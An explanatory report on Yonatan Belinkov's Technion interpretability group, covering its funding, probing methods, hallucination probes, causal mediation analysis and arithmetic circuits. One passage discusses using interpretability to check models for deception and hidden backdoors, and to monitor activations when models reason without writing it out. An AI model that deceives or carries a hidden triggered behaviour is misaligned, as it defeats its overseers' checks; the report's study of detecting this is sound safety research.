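# Yonatan Belinkov's interpretability and robustness group at the Technion

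## What is Belinkov's group, who funds it, and what does he expect of interpretability?

Yonatan Belinkov is an associate professor of computer science at the Technion – Israel Institute of Technology, in Haifa. His research group studies large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Most of its work is on interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal computations. The group has also used such explanations, for example to correct facts inside models and to remove private information from them. A smaller part of its work concerns robustness, or how well a model performs on input unlike the text it was trained on.

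Language models need this kind of study because nobody writes down the rules they follow. Developers choose a general design and a training procedure, and the procedure adjusts billions of unlabeled internal numbers until the model predicts well. In the Technion's *Meet Prof. Yonatan Belinkov* (2026), Belinkov describes interpretability as opening this "black box" to control the models and make them more reliable.

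### How a language model predicts the next word

Almost all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates them. The numbers the model computes at each layer are called activations. They change with the input, while the model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed.

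A layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information from one position in the text to another. For example, a good continuation of "Anna and David went to the market, and David gave an apple to" is "Anna", so some attention heads have to carry that name from the start of the sentence to its end. The MLP transforms the information at each position separately. It consists of many neurons, simple units that each respond to some pattern in the incoming numbers.

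After the last layer, the model turns the activations *h* at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

p = softmax(W_U · LN(h))

Here LN rescales the activations, W_U is a table of weights that gives each token a score, and softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and starts again.

Researchers find out which components matter for a prediction by deliberately changing a model's input, activations or weights and seeing how the output changes. These changes are called interventions. In activation patching, a common kind, they run the model on a second sentence with "Rachel" in place of "Anna" and copy one attention head's output from that run into the run on the first sentence. If the prediction shifts towards "Rachel", the head was helping to supply the name.

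### Career and group

Belinkov took a first degree in mathematics and Arabic studies at Tel Aviv University, then wrote a master's thesis there on the dialect of one Arab town while working as a software engineer. He did his PhD in James Glass's speech and language group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to his website, his thesis analysed how deep learning models for translation and speech recognition represent language internally. He finished it in 2018, so he was working on interpretability years before ChatGPT. After a postdoctoral position at Harvard, he joined the Technion in October 2020.

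He spent the 2025–26 academic year as a visiting scholar at Harvard's Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence together. The institute's *Research Roundup* (2026) still listed him as a visiting scholar in its July issue. He has presumably returned to Haifa since, as his website had invited postdocs to join him from fall 2026 and graduate students to apply for 2026–27. In May 2026 he was elected to the Israel Young Academy, a body of younger scientists.

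The group is part of the Technion's natural language processing laboratory. Tal Haklay and Anja Reusch listed the Technion as their affiliation on 2026 papers. Belinkov's other regular co-authors on recent work are Yaniv Nikankin, Dana Arad, Tomer Ashuach, Adi Simhi and Itay Itzhak. Hadas Orgad, formerly of the lab, has moved to the Kempner Institute. Two collaborators elsewhere are important to the research in this report. David Bau, of Northeastern University in Boston, has worked with Belinkov on how models store facts, and Aaron Mueller, of Boston University, has worked with him on how to find the components behind a given behaviour. Belinkov, Bau and Mueller also co-wrote a long survey of the field that appeared in March 2026.

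The group also works outside interpretability. The Technion NLP lab lists work on Hebrew and Arabic, the humanities, and biological language models, which treat proteins or DNA as text. Belinkov pursues the biological work with Tal Pupko of Tel Aviv University. The Kempner Institute reported one result, BetaDescribe, a system that uses a protein's amino acid sequence to write a description of what the protein does and where in the cell it is found.

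The robustness work goes back to Belinkov's time in Boston. In 2018 he and Yonatan Bisk presented *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* at ICLR, a machine learning conference. They tested translation systems on text with real human misspellings and on text in which they had swapped or scrambled letters. Systems that translated clean text well failed on sentences that people could still read with little trouble. The group's robustness research now covers a broader set of failures, including social bias and hallucination (confident false statements). For example, it has examined questions that a model answers correctly at first, but answers wrongly and with high certainty after a trivial change of wording. Belinkov has also asked whether more robust models are more interpretable, and the other way round, according to a project description from the Technion.

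### Funding

Public and philanthropic money pays for the research. The grant that comes closest to describing the group's whole programme is a Starting Grant from the European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's funder of basic research. Technion (2024) announced it that September. In that round, 11% of applications succeeded, and the 494 winners shared €780 million, an average of about €1.6 million each.

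The project's name is Control-LM (grant number 101165402). Its premise, as CORDIS's *Interpreting and controlling large language models* puts it in the EU's research database, is that anyone who wishes to control these systems "must first understand how they work". Four objectives follow:

- Find out how language models store and recall information, and develop ways to update and repair it.
- Explain how they reason and run simulations, and repair problems that arise from alignment, the stage of training meant to make a model behave as its developers intend.
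- Trace how training gives rise to a model's internal mechanisms, and develop finer control over the training process.
- Establish a standard benchmark, so that researchers can compare interpretability methods on equal terms.

The premise is open to question, because developers already steer models by training them further or rewording their prompts, and neither requires knowing how the model works inside. Experiments are needed to show whether that understanding adds anything to these easier methods, and the group's work on editing and unlearning includes some.

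Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker that now operates as Coefficient Giving, made an earlier award in 2023, jointly funding Belinkov and Bau for "An Initiative for the Interpretable Control of Artificial Intelligence". They planned to trace how large models process knowledge about the world. Belinkov said in the Technion's *Prestigious Grant Awarded to Prof. Yonatan Belinkov* that he expected the research to provide "new ways to control unexpected capabilities that may emerge in AI systems".

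The amount of the pair's award is not public, but the award is probably part of a larger programme. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) gives a total of $16,604,737 for that programme and lists 24 recipients, including Belinkov and Bau, but gives no individual amounts. An older version of the list, in Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022), has a lower total and includes Bau but not Belinkov. Belinkov therefore seems to have joined the programme after its first round of awards in April 2022, which would fit an announcement in 2023.

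The grantmaker has continued its support under its new name, Coefficient Giving. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) thank it for supporting four of the paper's authors, including Haklay and Belinkov. They also acknowledge Control-LM and grant 2942/25 from the Israel Science Foundation, the country's main public funder of basic research. In 2023 Belinkov also held an Early Career Faculty Fellowship from the Azrieli Foundation, a philanthropic body that supports young academics in Israel. By late 2025 he described himself as a former fellow.

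None of these funders is a technology company. The same paper by Haklay and colleagues lists the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab and Hyundai Motor Company under "additional support", but it does not say which authors they supported, and four of the eight authors work at MIT. This is weak evidence that companies fund Belinkov's group, and no industry grant to the group can be confirmed.

### What Belinkov expects of interpretability

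Belinkov gave the fullest account of his views in *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability*, a short talk on November 30, 2025, at an event of FAR.AI, a non-profit organisation for AI safety research. He began by saying that interpretability research goes back some forty years and is now a busy field, yet language models still made silly mistakes, such as claiming that half a decade is 2.5 years, and interpretability had not fixed them. He added that people were using the models for complex tasks anyway. This second point is more awkward for his field, since it means that the models had become useful without much help from research into how they work. A month earlier, in the abstract for a seminar of the same title at New York University, Belinkov (2025) had written that interpretability lagged behind the ways people use language models in practice.

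What is interpretability good for, then? Belinkov named scientific insight, the efficient repair of faults, and the monitoring of new capabilities as they emerge.

His example of insight was arithmetic. The group had found that a model solves sums largely with a small number of neurons, each sensitive to a rough numerical pattern. This is something between memorising the answers and learning a general procedure for adding. Belinkov suggested that "maybe" the same is true of language models well beyond arithmetic.

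Belinkov's first example of repairing a model involved one that could not count a zebra's legs in a picture. Models that take both images and text often do worse when they receive information as an image than as text. The group compared the components the models use in each case and found that they differ. It then narrowed the gap with some simple interventions while the model was running. Belinkov also described two methods for removing information from a model's weights, one for personal data and the other for dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a virus.

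He said only that interesting work on monitoring existed and that he would not discuss it, so his group's results in the talk supported two of the three uses. The case for monitoring has since grown stronger, but the evidence comes from outside his group. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the interpretability team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has moved away from its long-term attempt to understand neural networks completely and now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. People who read only a model's output may therefore miss more, which makes inspecting the activations directly more valuable.

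Belinkov acknowledged that interpretability had so far dealt with simple tasks and small models, and that even this took a lot of work. To scale it up, he called for better core algorithms, better evaluation, and automation, including AI agents that carry out the research themselves. His group has worked on MIB, a benchmark for interpretability methods, and has tested such an agent, with mixed results.

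Belinkov remains ambitious despite these concessions. In the 2026 Technion interview, he said he hoped to detect hallucinations in advance and intervene. He also asked how he could delete what ChatGPT knows about him, or automatically remove instructions for building a bomb. Methods that alter a model's weights require access to those weights, and OpenAI has not released ChatGPT's. An academic group can develop such a method on models with public weights, but OpenAI would have to apply it to ChatGPT.

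### Should research have to lead to action?

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, May 2026), a position paper, gives a more exact meaning to the word "actionable" in the title of Belinkov's talk. Its twelve authors include Haklay and Reusch from his group but not Belinkov, so it should not be read as his view. The paper proposes to judge interpretability research by the decisions it makes possible. It calls work actionable if it produces insights about a model that guide actions towards some goal outside interpretability, such as better performance or improved safety. An action means a decision that people would not have taken without the insight.

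The paper rates how actionable research is by two measures, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely researchers spell out what someone should do with their findings. "Could inform safety research" scores low, and a specification with implementation details scores high. Validation is how well they have shown that the action works. Belinkov's own examples vary on these measures. The methods for removing information from a model score well on both, because they specify an exact change to the weights and its effects have been tested. The arithmetic finding comes with no recommended action, at least not yet.

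Orgad and colleagues blame the shortage of actionable work partly on incentives. Researchers can publish a new method without showing that it is useful, and reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as engineering. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers were marked as not actionable enough by at least one reviewer. Orgad and colleagues also repeat Belinkov's complaint about simple tasks and small models. Many studies look only at the prediction of a single next token, while people use models to write at length.

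Interpretability researchers tend to measure their methods against one another. Orgad and colleagues' harder demand is that these methods compete with the ordinary alternatives, prompting (giving a model better instructions) and fine-tuning (training it further on chosen examples). This is a risk for the field, because its methods may do worse. Orgad and colleagues cite AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models, on which prompting and fine-tuning often did better than interpretability methods. Results like that count against the premise of Control-LM, at least where the aim is only to change how a model behaves.

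Orgad and colleagues argue that interpretability is needed to check a model for dangerous behaviour. They question whether anyone could credibly claim that a model has no capacity for deception without understanding how it reaches its decisions. They also doubt that testing from the outside could rule out a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that some trigger sets off. Prompting doesn't help with either problem. But they acknowledge that verifying the absence of dangerous mechanisms remains largely unsolved, even for models with public weights.

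Bau, Belinkov's long-standing collaborator, objects to the whole approach. In a December 2025 essay defending curiosity, he argued that nobody can yet predict which techniques will turn out to be useful, so curiosity-driven research deserves support for its own sake. Orgad and colleagues reply that they only want the field to keep track of what its findings enable, not to make every study actionable straight away. But their own examples give Bau some support. They trace several successful model-editing methods to a 2021 study that described MLP layers as a kind of memory and proposed no specific action.

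Belinkov's position is between the two. He wants interpretability to have practical effects, and in an interview with Lang (2025), in *Kempner Institute Welcomes Yonatan Belinkov and Daphna Weinshall as Visiting Scholars*, he spoke of scaling it up to "more realistic use cases". But he put scientific insight first among its uses and did not say that insight needed a later application to justify it. He also differs from his younger colleagues on what the field lacks. Orgad and colleagues think it has enough methods but lacks criteria for judging them. Belinkov also asked for better evaluation, but he ended his talk with a call for new algorithms and tools, which suggests that he does not think existing methods are good enough for the models people use.

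## What can a probe reveal about a language model, and what can it not?

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of a text from a model's activations. If it predicts well on new text, the activations carry information about that property, but the model may not use it. Belinkov worked with probes during his doctorate and later wrote a critical survey of them. His group now uses them to study why language models make false statements.

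### How probing works

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gave the parts of a probing experiment a common notation. The original model *f* turns an input *x* into an output, and its developers have trained it on a dataset D_O. Its activations at layer *l* are f_l(x). The probe *g* takes these activations and predicts a property *z*, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. An experiment then has four steps:

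1. Freeze *f*, so that its weights no longer change.
2. Run *f* on a second dataset, D_P, which comes with labels for *z*, and save f_l(x) for every word.
3. Train *g* on part of D_P to predict *z* from f_l(x).
4. Measure the accuracy of *g* on text it has not seen. This score is PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P).

The score depends on all four things in the brackets, so a low score may mean that the model lacks the information, or just that the probe was too simple or D_P was too small. In information-theoretic terms, training *g* amounts to estimating the mutual information I(z; h), which is how much knowing the activations *h* reduces uncertainty about *z*.

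Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues published an early probing study in 2017, *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?* They trained recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, to translate TED talks from Arabic, German, French and Czech into English, and from Arabic into Hebrew and German. They then froze each network and probed it for parts of speech and for morphology, the way a word's form marks things like number.

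Probes were much more accurate on systems that process words letter by letter than on systems that treat each word as a single unit. On Arabic-to-English translation, with hand-checked labels, probe accuracy was 93.7% for the first kind and 80.3% for the second. In the Arabic-to-Hebrew system, the gap reached 37.6 percentage points on words absent from the training text. This is probably because Arabic marks "the" with a prefix and most plurals with a suffix, which a letter-based system can detect.

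A probe predicted parts of speech better from the translation model's first layer than from its second, even though adding the second layer improved the translations. Belinkov and colleagues suggested that lower layers capture more about word structure and higher layers more about meaning. A probe could also read Arabic morphology better from a model that translated Arabic into English than from one that translated it into Hebrew, although Hebrew morphology is much closer to that of Arabic.

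### Did the model learn the property, or did the probe?

A probe's accuracy, such as the 87.8% in an example from Belinkov's survey, is hard to interpret without a comparison. Researchers can compare it with the accuracy of always guessing the most common label, with human performance, or with the accuracy of a probe on a copy of the model with random weights. A probe can recover a good deal even from the random copy, so beating chance isn't enough for a score to count as high.

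A harder problem is that the probe itself learns. With enough training data, a powerful classifier may learn to tag parts of speech from activations that do little more than identify each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed, so that "dog" might always carry tag 17. No linguistic knowledge helps with this control task, and a probe can solve it only by memorising. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

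SEL = PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P) − PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P,Rand)

Hewitt and Liang applied this to ELMo, a language model that predates the transformer-based ones. A linear probe, which only computes weighted sums of the activations, had a selectivity of 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units was slightly more accurate, but its selectivity was only 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5. It could memorise random tags almost as well as it could learn real ones, so we can learn little about ELMo from its accuracy. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 while barely reducing accuracy.

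Selectivity can also reverse the ranking of layers. ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). This weakens the similar finding about layers in translation systems, because Belinkov and colleagues had used a probe with a hidden layer, typically of 500 units. Their finding about letters is stronger, because a probe cannot have memorised the tags of words absent from its training data.

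Control tasks have critics too. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Tiago Pimentel and colleagues pointed out that a control task always gives a word the same tag, whereas a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. They preferred to apply some function *c* to the activations and measure how much information about the property the function removes, I(z; h) − I(z; c(h)). In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Elena Voita and Ivan Titov instead measured how compactly one can encode the labels given the activations, which penalizes complex probes. According to Belinkov, later work found Pimentel's criterion almost equivalent to selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still presents selectivity as the way to check a probe's accuracy.

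### Does the model use what the probe finds?

Even a selective probe may find information that plays no part in the model's behaviour. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, using models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They built a dataset in which every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help a model decide. They trained some models on this dataset and others on an equally large sample of ordinary sentences, then probed both for tense. Guessing would score 50%, but in one typical design the probe scored 82.8% on the model trained only on past-tense sentences and 82.9% on the model trained on ordinary ones.

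Much of the information came from the models' initial word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, both scores fell to about 63%, still above chance. They also made up a task in which only the first letter of a string mattered, and scattered the letter "c" through the strings at random. A probe could still detect which strings contained it, so models evidently store some information that their task doesn't require.

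The remedy is to remove the property and see what happens. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, trained a linear probe, deleted from the activations the directions it relied on, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than guessing the commonest label. They then let the model finish its computation from the altered activations. Since any damage might hurt a model, they compared the result with deleting the same number of random directions. Their model was BERT, an early transformer, which predicted words with about 94% accuracy before they changed anything. (The figure is so high because BERT could see the words in question.)

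| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Word prediction without the property (%) | Word prediction without random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Grammatical relations | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Beginnings of phrases | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

BERT seems to use part-of-speech information to predict words, but at this layer it can predict them without information about where phrases begin, even though a probe finds that information easily. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had no clear relation to how much a property mattered for prediction. The evidence on grammatical relations is weaker than the drop to 7.1% suggests, because removing them took out 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random dimensions lowered accuracy nearly as much.

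Deleting one property may also delete others correlated with it. To check, Elazar and colleagues restored the property as an extra input and retrained the layers that followed. Word prediction returned to nearly its original level or above it in every case except grammatical relations. The method is also limited to removing information that a linear probe can detect.

Probes sometimes find features that a model uses. Belinkov cites an experiment in which Mario Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for singular and plural to adjust a language model's activations, and the model then got better at matching verbs to their subjects. Researchers have to intervene on a model to tell whether it uses a feature that a probe finds. Causal mediation analysis, which Belinkov's group has used since 2020, is a way to intervene without a probe.

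Two more of Belinkov's objections had only partial remedies when he wrote. Researchers can probe for a property only as a particular dataset represents it, and few had studied how much the choice of dataset matters. They must also decide in advance what to look for, although one group had tried using a probe to find categories that had not been specified beforehand. He concluded that probes can support relative claims, such as that a property is easier to extract from one layer than another, but hardly any absolute claims about how good a model's representations are. He also found few cases in which probing had helped anyone build a better model. In one, evidence that lower layers handle local patterns led researchers to design a faster question-answering system.

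### Probing for errors

The group's recent work uses the same method to predict a different property *z*, whether the model's own answer is correct. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) let four models answer questions freely, marked the answers, and trained linear probes to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

A probe's results depend heavily on which token it reads. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", the best token to read is "Hartford", the exact answer. The signal is strong just after the question, fades as the model writes, peaks at the exact answer, and rises again near the end, though not as high. Earlier work had mostly read the last token or the end of the question.

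Orgad and colleagues measured detection by AUC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The table compares their probes with the best of several methods that need no probe, such as looking at output token probabilities or asking the model whether its answer is true.

| Model and questions | Best method without a probe | Probe on last token | Probe on exact answer |
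|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, trivia | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B, pronouns | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral 7B, maths | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B, trivia | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 8B, pronouns | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3 8B, maths | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

These probes transfer poorly. A probe trained on one of the ten datasets usually did better than chance on another, but rarely better than the model's output probabilities, which need no training. The exceptions were mostly pairs of tasks that require similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models have several signals of correctness, each tied to a kind of task, rather than one general signal of truth. They advised caution in using such probes in practice.

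They also sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. Accuracy rose on all three tasks they tried, in some cases by 30 to 40 points on questions where the model did not favor the right answer. This suggested that a model could encode the right answer internally and still give a wrong one repeatedly.

### Do models know more than they show?

To test that idea, one needs a definition of knowing. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, pair every correct answer to a question with every plausible wrong one, and score each answer by some method:

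K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

A model has hidden knowledge if a score computed from its activations gives a higher average K than any score based on its output probabilities. For example, Gemma 2 9B was asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. Ranking answers by how likely the model was to write them put 3 of 8 pairs in the right order. Asking the model whether each answer was true put 5 pairs in the right order, and a linear probe ordered all 8 correctly.

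Over about 1,700 questions and three models, the probe's K averaged 40% higher, in relative terms, than the best alternative's. The gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 answers brought a smaller practical gain, raising accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%.

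Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, define knowledge by behaviour instead. They ask a model each question six times and count the answer as known if the model is right every time. They then change the prompt, for example by adding typos or an instruction to be truthful. With the new prompts, the models got 3% to 14% of the known questions wrong. Llama 3.1 8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when told to be accurate. Part of the change may be due to the new prompts having one worked example, while the original ones had three.

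To check their classification, Simhi and colleagues added the average difference between activations on right and wrong answers to the model's activations as it answered. This intervention supplies no new facts, so it should help mainly where the model already has them. On trivia questions, it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known answers and 5% to 7% of other errors. A probe trained on errors from one kind of prompt also worked nearly as well on errors from the other kinds.

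### Do these findings escape the survey's objections?

There is now somewhat less reason to worry that the probe, rather than the model, does the learning. All three studies use linear probes, which Hewitt and Liang found more selective, and Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, found that non-linear probes rarely add more than 0.01 to AUC. Aiersilan's linear probes reached 0.904 to 1.000, but scores this high call for some suspicion because *Confidently Wrong* (2026) warns that results in this field are very sensitive to how the benchmarks are built.

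Researchers can also adapt control tasks to the new probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written-out reasoning will help when copied into a run without that reasoning. Activations from early positions in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could succeed just by detecting position. The paper tests for this by shuffling the labels within each position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis did better than their shuffled controls.

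But a probe for correctness may succeed by detecting that a question is hard for any model, which random labels do not expose. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026), from Belinkov's group, tested this by using one model's activations on a question to predict whether another model would answer it correctly. On the full test sets, this worked about as well as using the second model's own activations, because models tend to fail on the same questions. Where the two models differed in correctness, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in maths. So a model's activations contain some information about its own factual correctness that another model's do not, but much less than the raw scores suggest. These probes read only the question, so the result does not settle what the stronger signal at the exact answer contains.

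A probe that seems to reveal hidden knowledge may be detecting something already visible in the model's output. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96, while the gap between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" achieved 0.89. The model was biased towards "yes", and correcting for this one bias raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. When models wrote free answers, ten simple features of the answer's text matched or outperformed probes on new data.

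The bias towards yes cannot explain the results of Gekhman and colleagues, because K depends only on how the answers are ranked, and their comparison already included the model's own judgment of whether each answer was true. The ten text features are a more serious challenge, because Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on labelled answers and compared it with scores that involved no such training. A classifier trained only on the text of the answers would be a fairer comparison. Until someone tests one on their questions, the 40% is best read as an upper estimate.

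The claim that models make mistakes about things they know is better supported, because researchers can test it without probes. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested a Claude model on questions with two candidate answers, and separately on the two facts needed to choose between them. About 61% of the model's errors were on questions where it had got both facts right.

Only Simhi and colleagues intervened on the model, so it is still unknown whether models use the information behind most of these signals. This matters less to someone who only wants a warning that an answer is false, and that warning can come from a different model. *Grounding Probes* (2026) has a second model read statements and probes its activations to detect those that a source text does not support. Such a probe does not show what information the first model encodes, but it works even when the first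 model's weights are secret.

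## How does the group find the parts of a model that cause its behaviour?

Belinkov's group relies on causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an input's effect on the output passes through a chosen internal component. The method comes from statistics. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects their recovery. Mediation analysis separates the drug's direct effect on recovery from its effect through the aspirin. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann et al., 2020) applied this method to language models, treating neurons and attention heads as the intermediate steps, like the aspirin. Belinkov was one of the paper's three lead authors.

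### Tracing gender bias through a model

After "The nurse said that", a language model may continue with "she" or "he". Vig and colleagues measured bias as the ratio of the two probabilities:

y = p(he) / p(she)

A ratio of 1 means no bias, and a ratio below 1 means the model follows the stereotype that nurses are women. For "doctor" and other professions that people associate with men, the numerator and denominator are swapped.

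They then replaced "nurse" with "man" and looked at how the ratio changed. Write y(a, b) for the ratio when the text contains word *a* and one chosen component has the activation it would have for word *b*. The three effects are:

- Total effect = y(man, man) / y(nurse, nurse) − 1
- Direct effect = y(man, nurse) / y(nurse, nurse) − 1
- Indirect effect = y(nurse, man) / y(nurse, nurse) − 1

In an example with invented numbers, a model reading a text with "nurse" gives "he" a probability of 10% and "she" 40%, so the ratio of "he" to "she" is 0.25. With "man" instead, the probabilities are 60% and 10%, so the ratio is 6 and the total effect is 6/0.25 − 1 = 23. To measure the indirect effect of one neuron, researchers keep "nurse" in the text but give the neuron its activation from the "man" run. If "he" then gets 15% and "she" 30%, the ratio is 0.5 and the indirect effect is 0.5/0.25 − 1 = 1.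 To measure the direct effect, they use "man" in the text but hold the neuron at its activation for "nurse". If the ratio is then 5.5, the direct effect is 5.5/0.25 − 1 = 21. The indirect effect is much smaller than the total effect, so very little of the word's effect passes through this neuron.

The direct and indirect effects add up to 22 in this example, while the total effect is 23. The sum can differ from the total because a model is not linear and the two routes can interact. In the real models, the sum came close to the total, which surprised Vig and colleagues.

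The study centred on five sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, from 82 million weights to about 1.6 billion. To study neurons, it used 2,873 prompts made from 17 sentence templates and 169 professions. To study attention heads, it used two existing datasets, Winobias and Winogender, with sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". A model that links "she" to the nurse is likely to continue with "was caring", while one that links it to the farmer is more likely to continue with "was screaming". The intervention in these sentences was to change "she" to "he".

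A few components accounted for most of the effect. In the second-smallest model, changing 10 of the 144 attention heads had as much effect on Winobias as changing all of them, and the most important heads were in the middle layers. Changing a tiny fraction of the neurons also had as much effect as changing all of them, but most of these neurons were in the initial word vectors and the first layer.

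Larger models were generally more biased on Winobias, where the total effect rose from 0.12 in the smallest model to 1.05 in the largest. On the professions, the effect did not rise steadily with size. It was 131 in the smallest model, between 97 and 116 in the next three, and 225 in the largest. A model with random weights had an effect of only 0.12 on the professions, so the bias came from training.

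The large numbers for professions partly reflect harmless knowledge of English. A model should continue "The man said that" with "he", and this raises the total effect even if the model has no stereotype about nurses. A neuron with a high indirect effect may therefore carry information about gender in general. The results on Winobias are better evidence of stereotyping, since "he" could refer to either the nurse or the farmer.

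### From components to circuits

Researchers measure the indirect effect by activation patching, as in the earlier example with Anna and Rachel. They also use patching to find a circuit, the subset of components and connections that carries out a task. They replace each component's activation in turn with its activation from a second prompt that calls for a different answer, and keep the components with the largest effects. Then they replace the activations of everything outside this set and check whether the model still behaves as before.

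The results of patching depend heavily on the second prompt. If the two prompts differ only in a name, patching finds components that carry the name and misses those that do the same thing in both runs. The ROME method for editing facts starts with a related search called causal tracing.

Researchers also have to choose which kind of unit to patch. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Belinkov and Bau co-wrote, organises the field around this choice. Whole layers are quick to test because there are few of them. But all the model's information passes through each layer, so replacing a layer's entire output has the same effect as changing the input and explains little.

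Neurons are more precise, and researchers can test them one by one. But a neuron may respond to several unrelated things, and a concept may be spread over many neurons. Testing every possible group drawn from *n* neurons would take 2^n − 1 experiments. Attention heads are fewer, and researchers can use them to see how information moves between words. But heads tend to have several roles, and when researchers disable one head, others may compensate, making the disabled head look unimportant.

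The last option is to learn new units from the activations, for example with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features. These features are often easier to interpret than neurons, but they depend on the autoencoder's training and may include things the original model does not compute. Mueller and colleagues recommend learned features for explaining behaviour, and think whole layers may be enough for editing it.

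Since then, the case for neurons has become stronger. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can now understand most neurons even in very large models. Shone and Dunlap (2026), working at Anthropic, found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Large models are still not simple, though. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) counted how many neurons a model needs on each token to keep its predictions almost unchanged, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

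### How do language models do arithmetic?

The group traced its most detailed circuit down to single neurons. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models do arithmetic with a general procedure or from memory. They studied four models with public weights, mainly Llama 3 8B, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =".

Nikankin and colleagues patched each attention head and MLP at each position with its activation from another sum, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far this moved the model from the original sum's answer towards the other sum's answer. Only a few heads mattered. These copy the numbers and the operator to the final position, where MLPs in the second half of the model produce the answer. When everything outside this circuit was replaced with average activations, the circuit scored 0.96 out of 1 for faithfulness. This measure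 is based on how close the right answer's score comes to the highest score of any token, so 0.96 does not mean that the circuit alone solved 96% of the sums.

Nikankin and colleagues then patched single neurons and found that about 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough. One neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to different patterns, such as an even first number. The subtraction 226 − 68 activates several of these neurons. Each makes 158 slightly more likely, and together they make it the model's answer. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics". An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of pattern.

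Two tests support the claim. In the first, the researchers switched off all neurons of one type. Accuracy on sums that fit that type's pattern fell by 29 points on average, from 95%, and fell less on other sums. In the second, they used the numbers in each sum to work out which patterns should apply, then switched off neurons of those types. This lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons for unrelated patterns. The second test is more convincing because it shows that the patterns a sum fits are enough to identify the neurons that matter for it.

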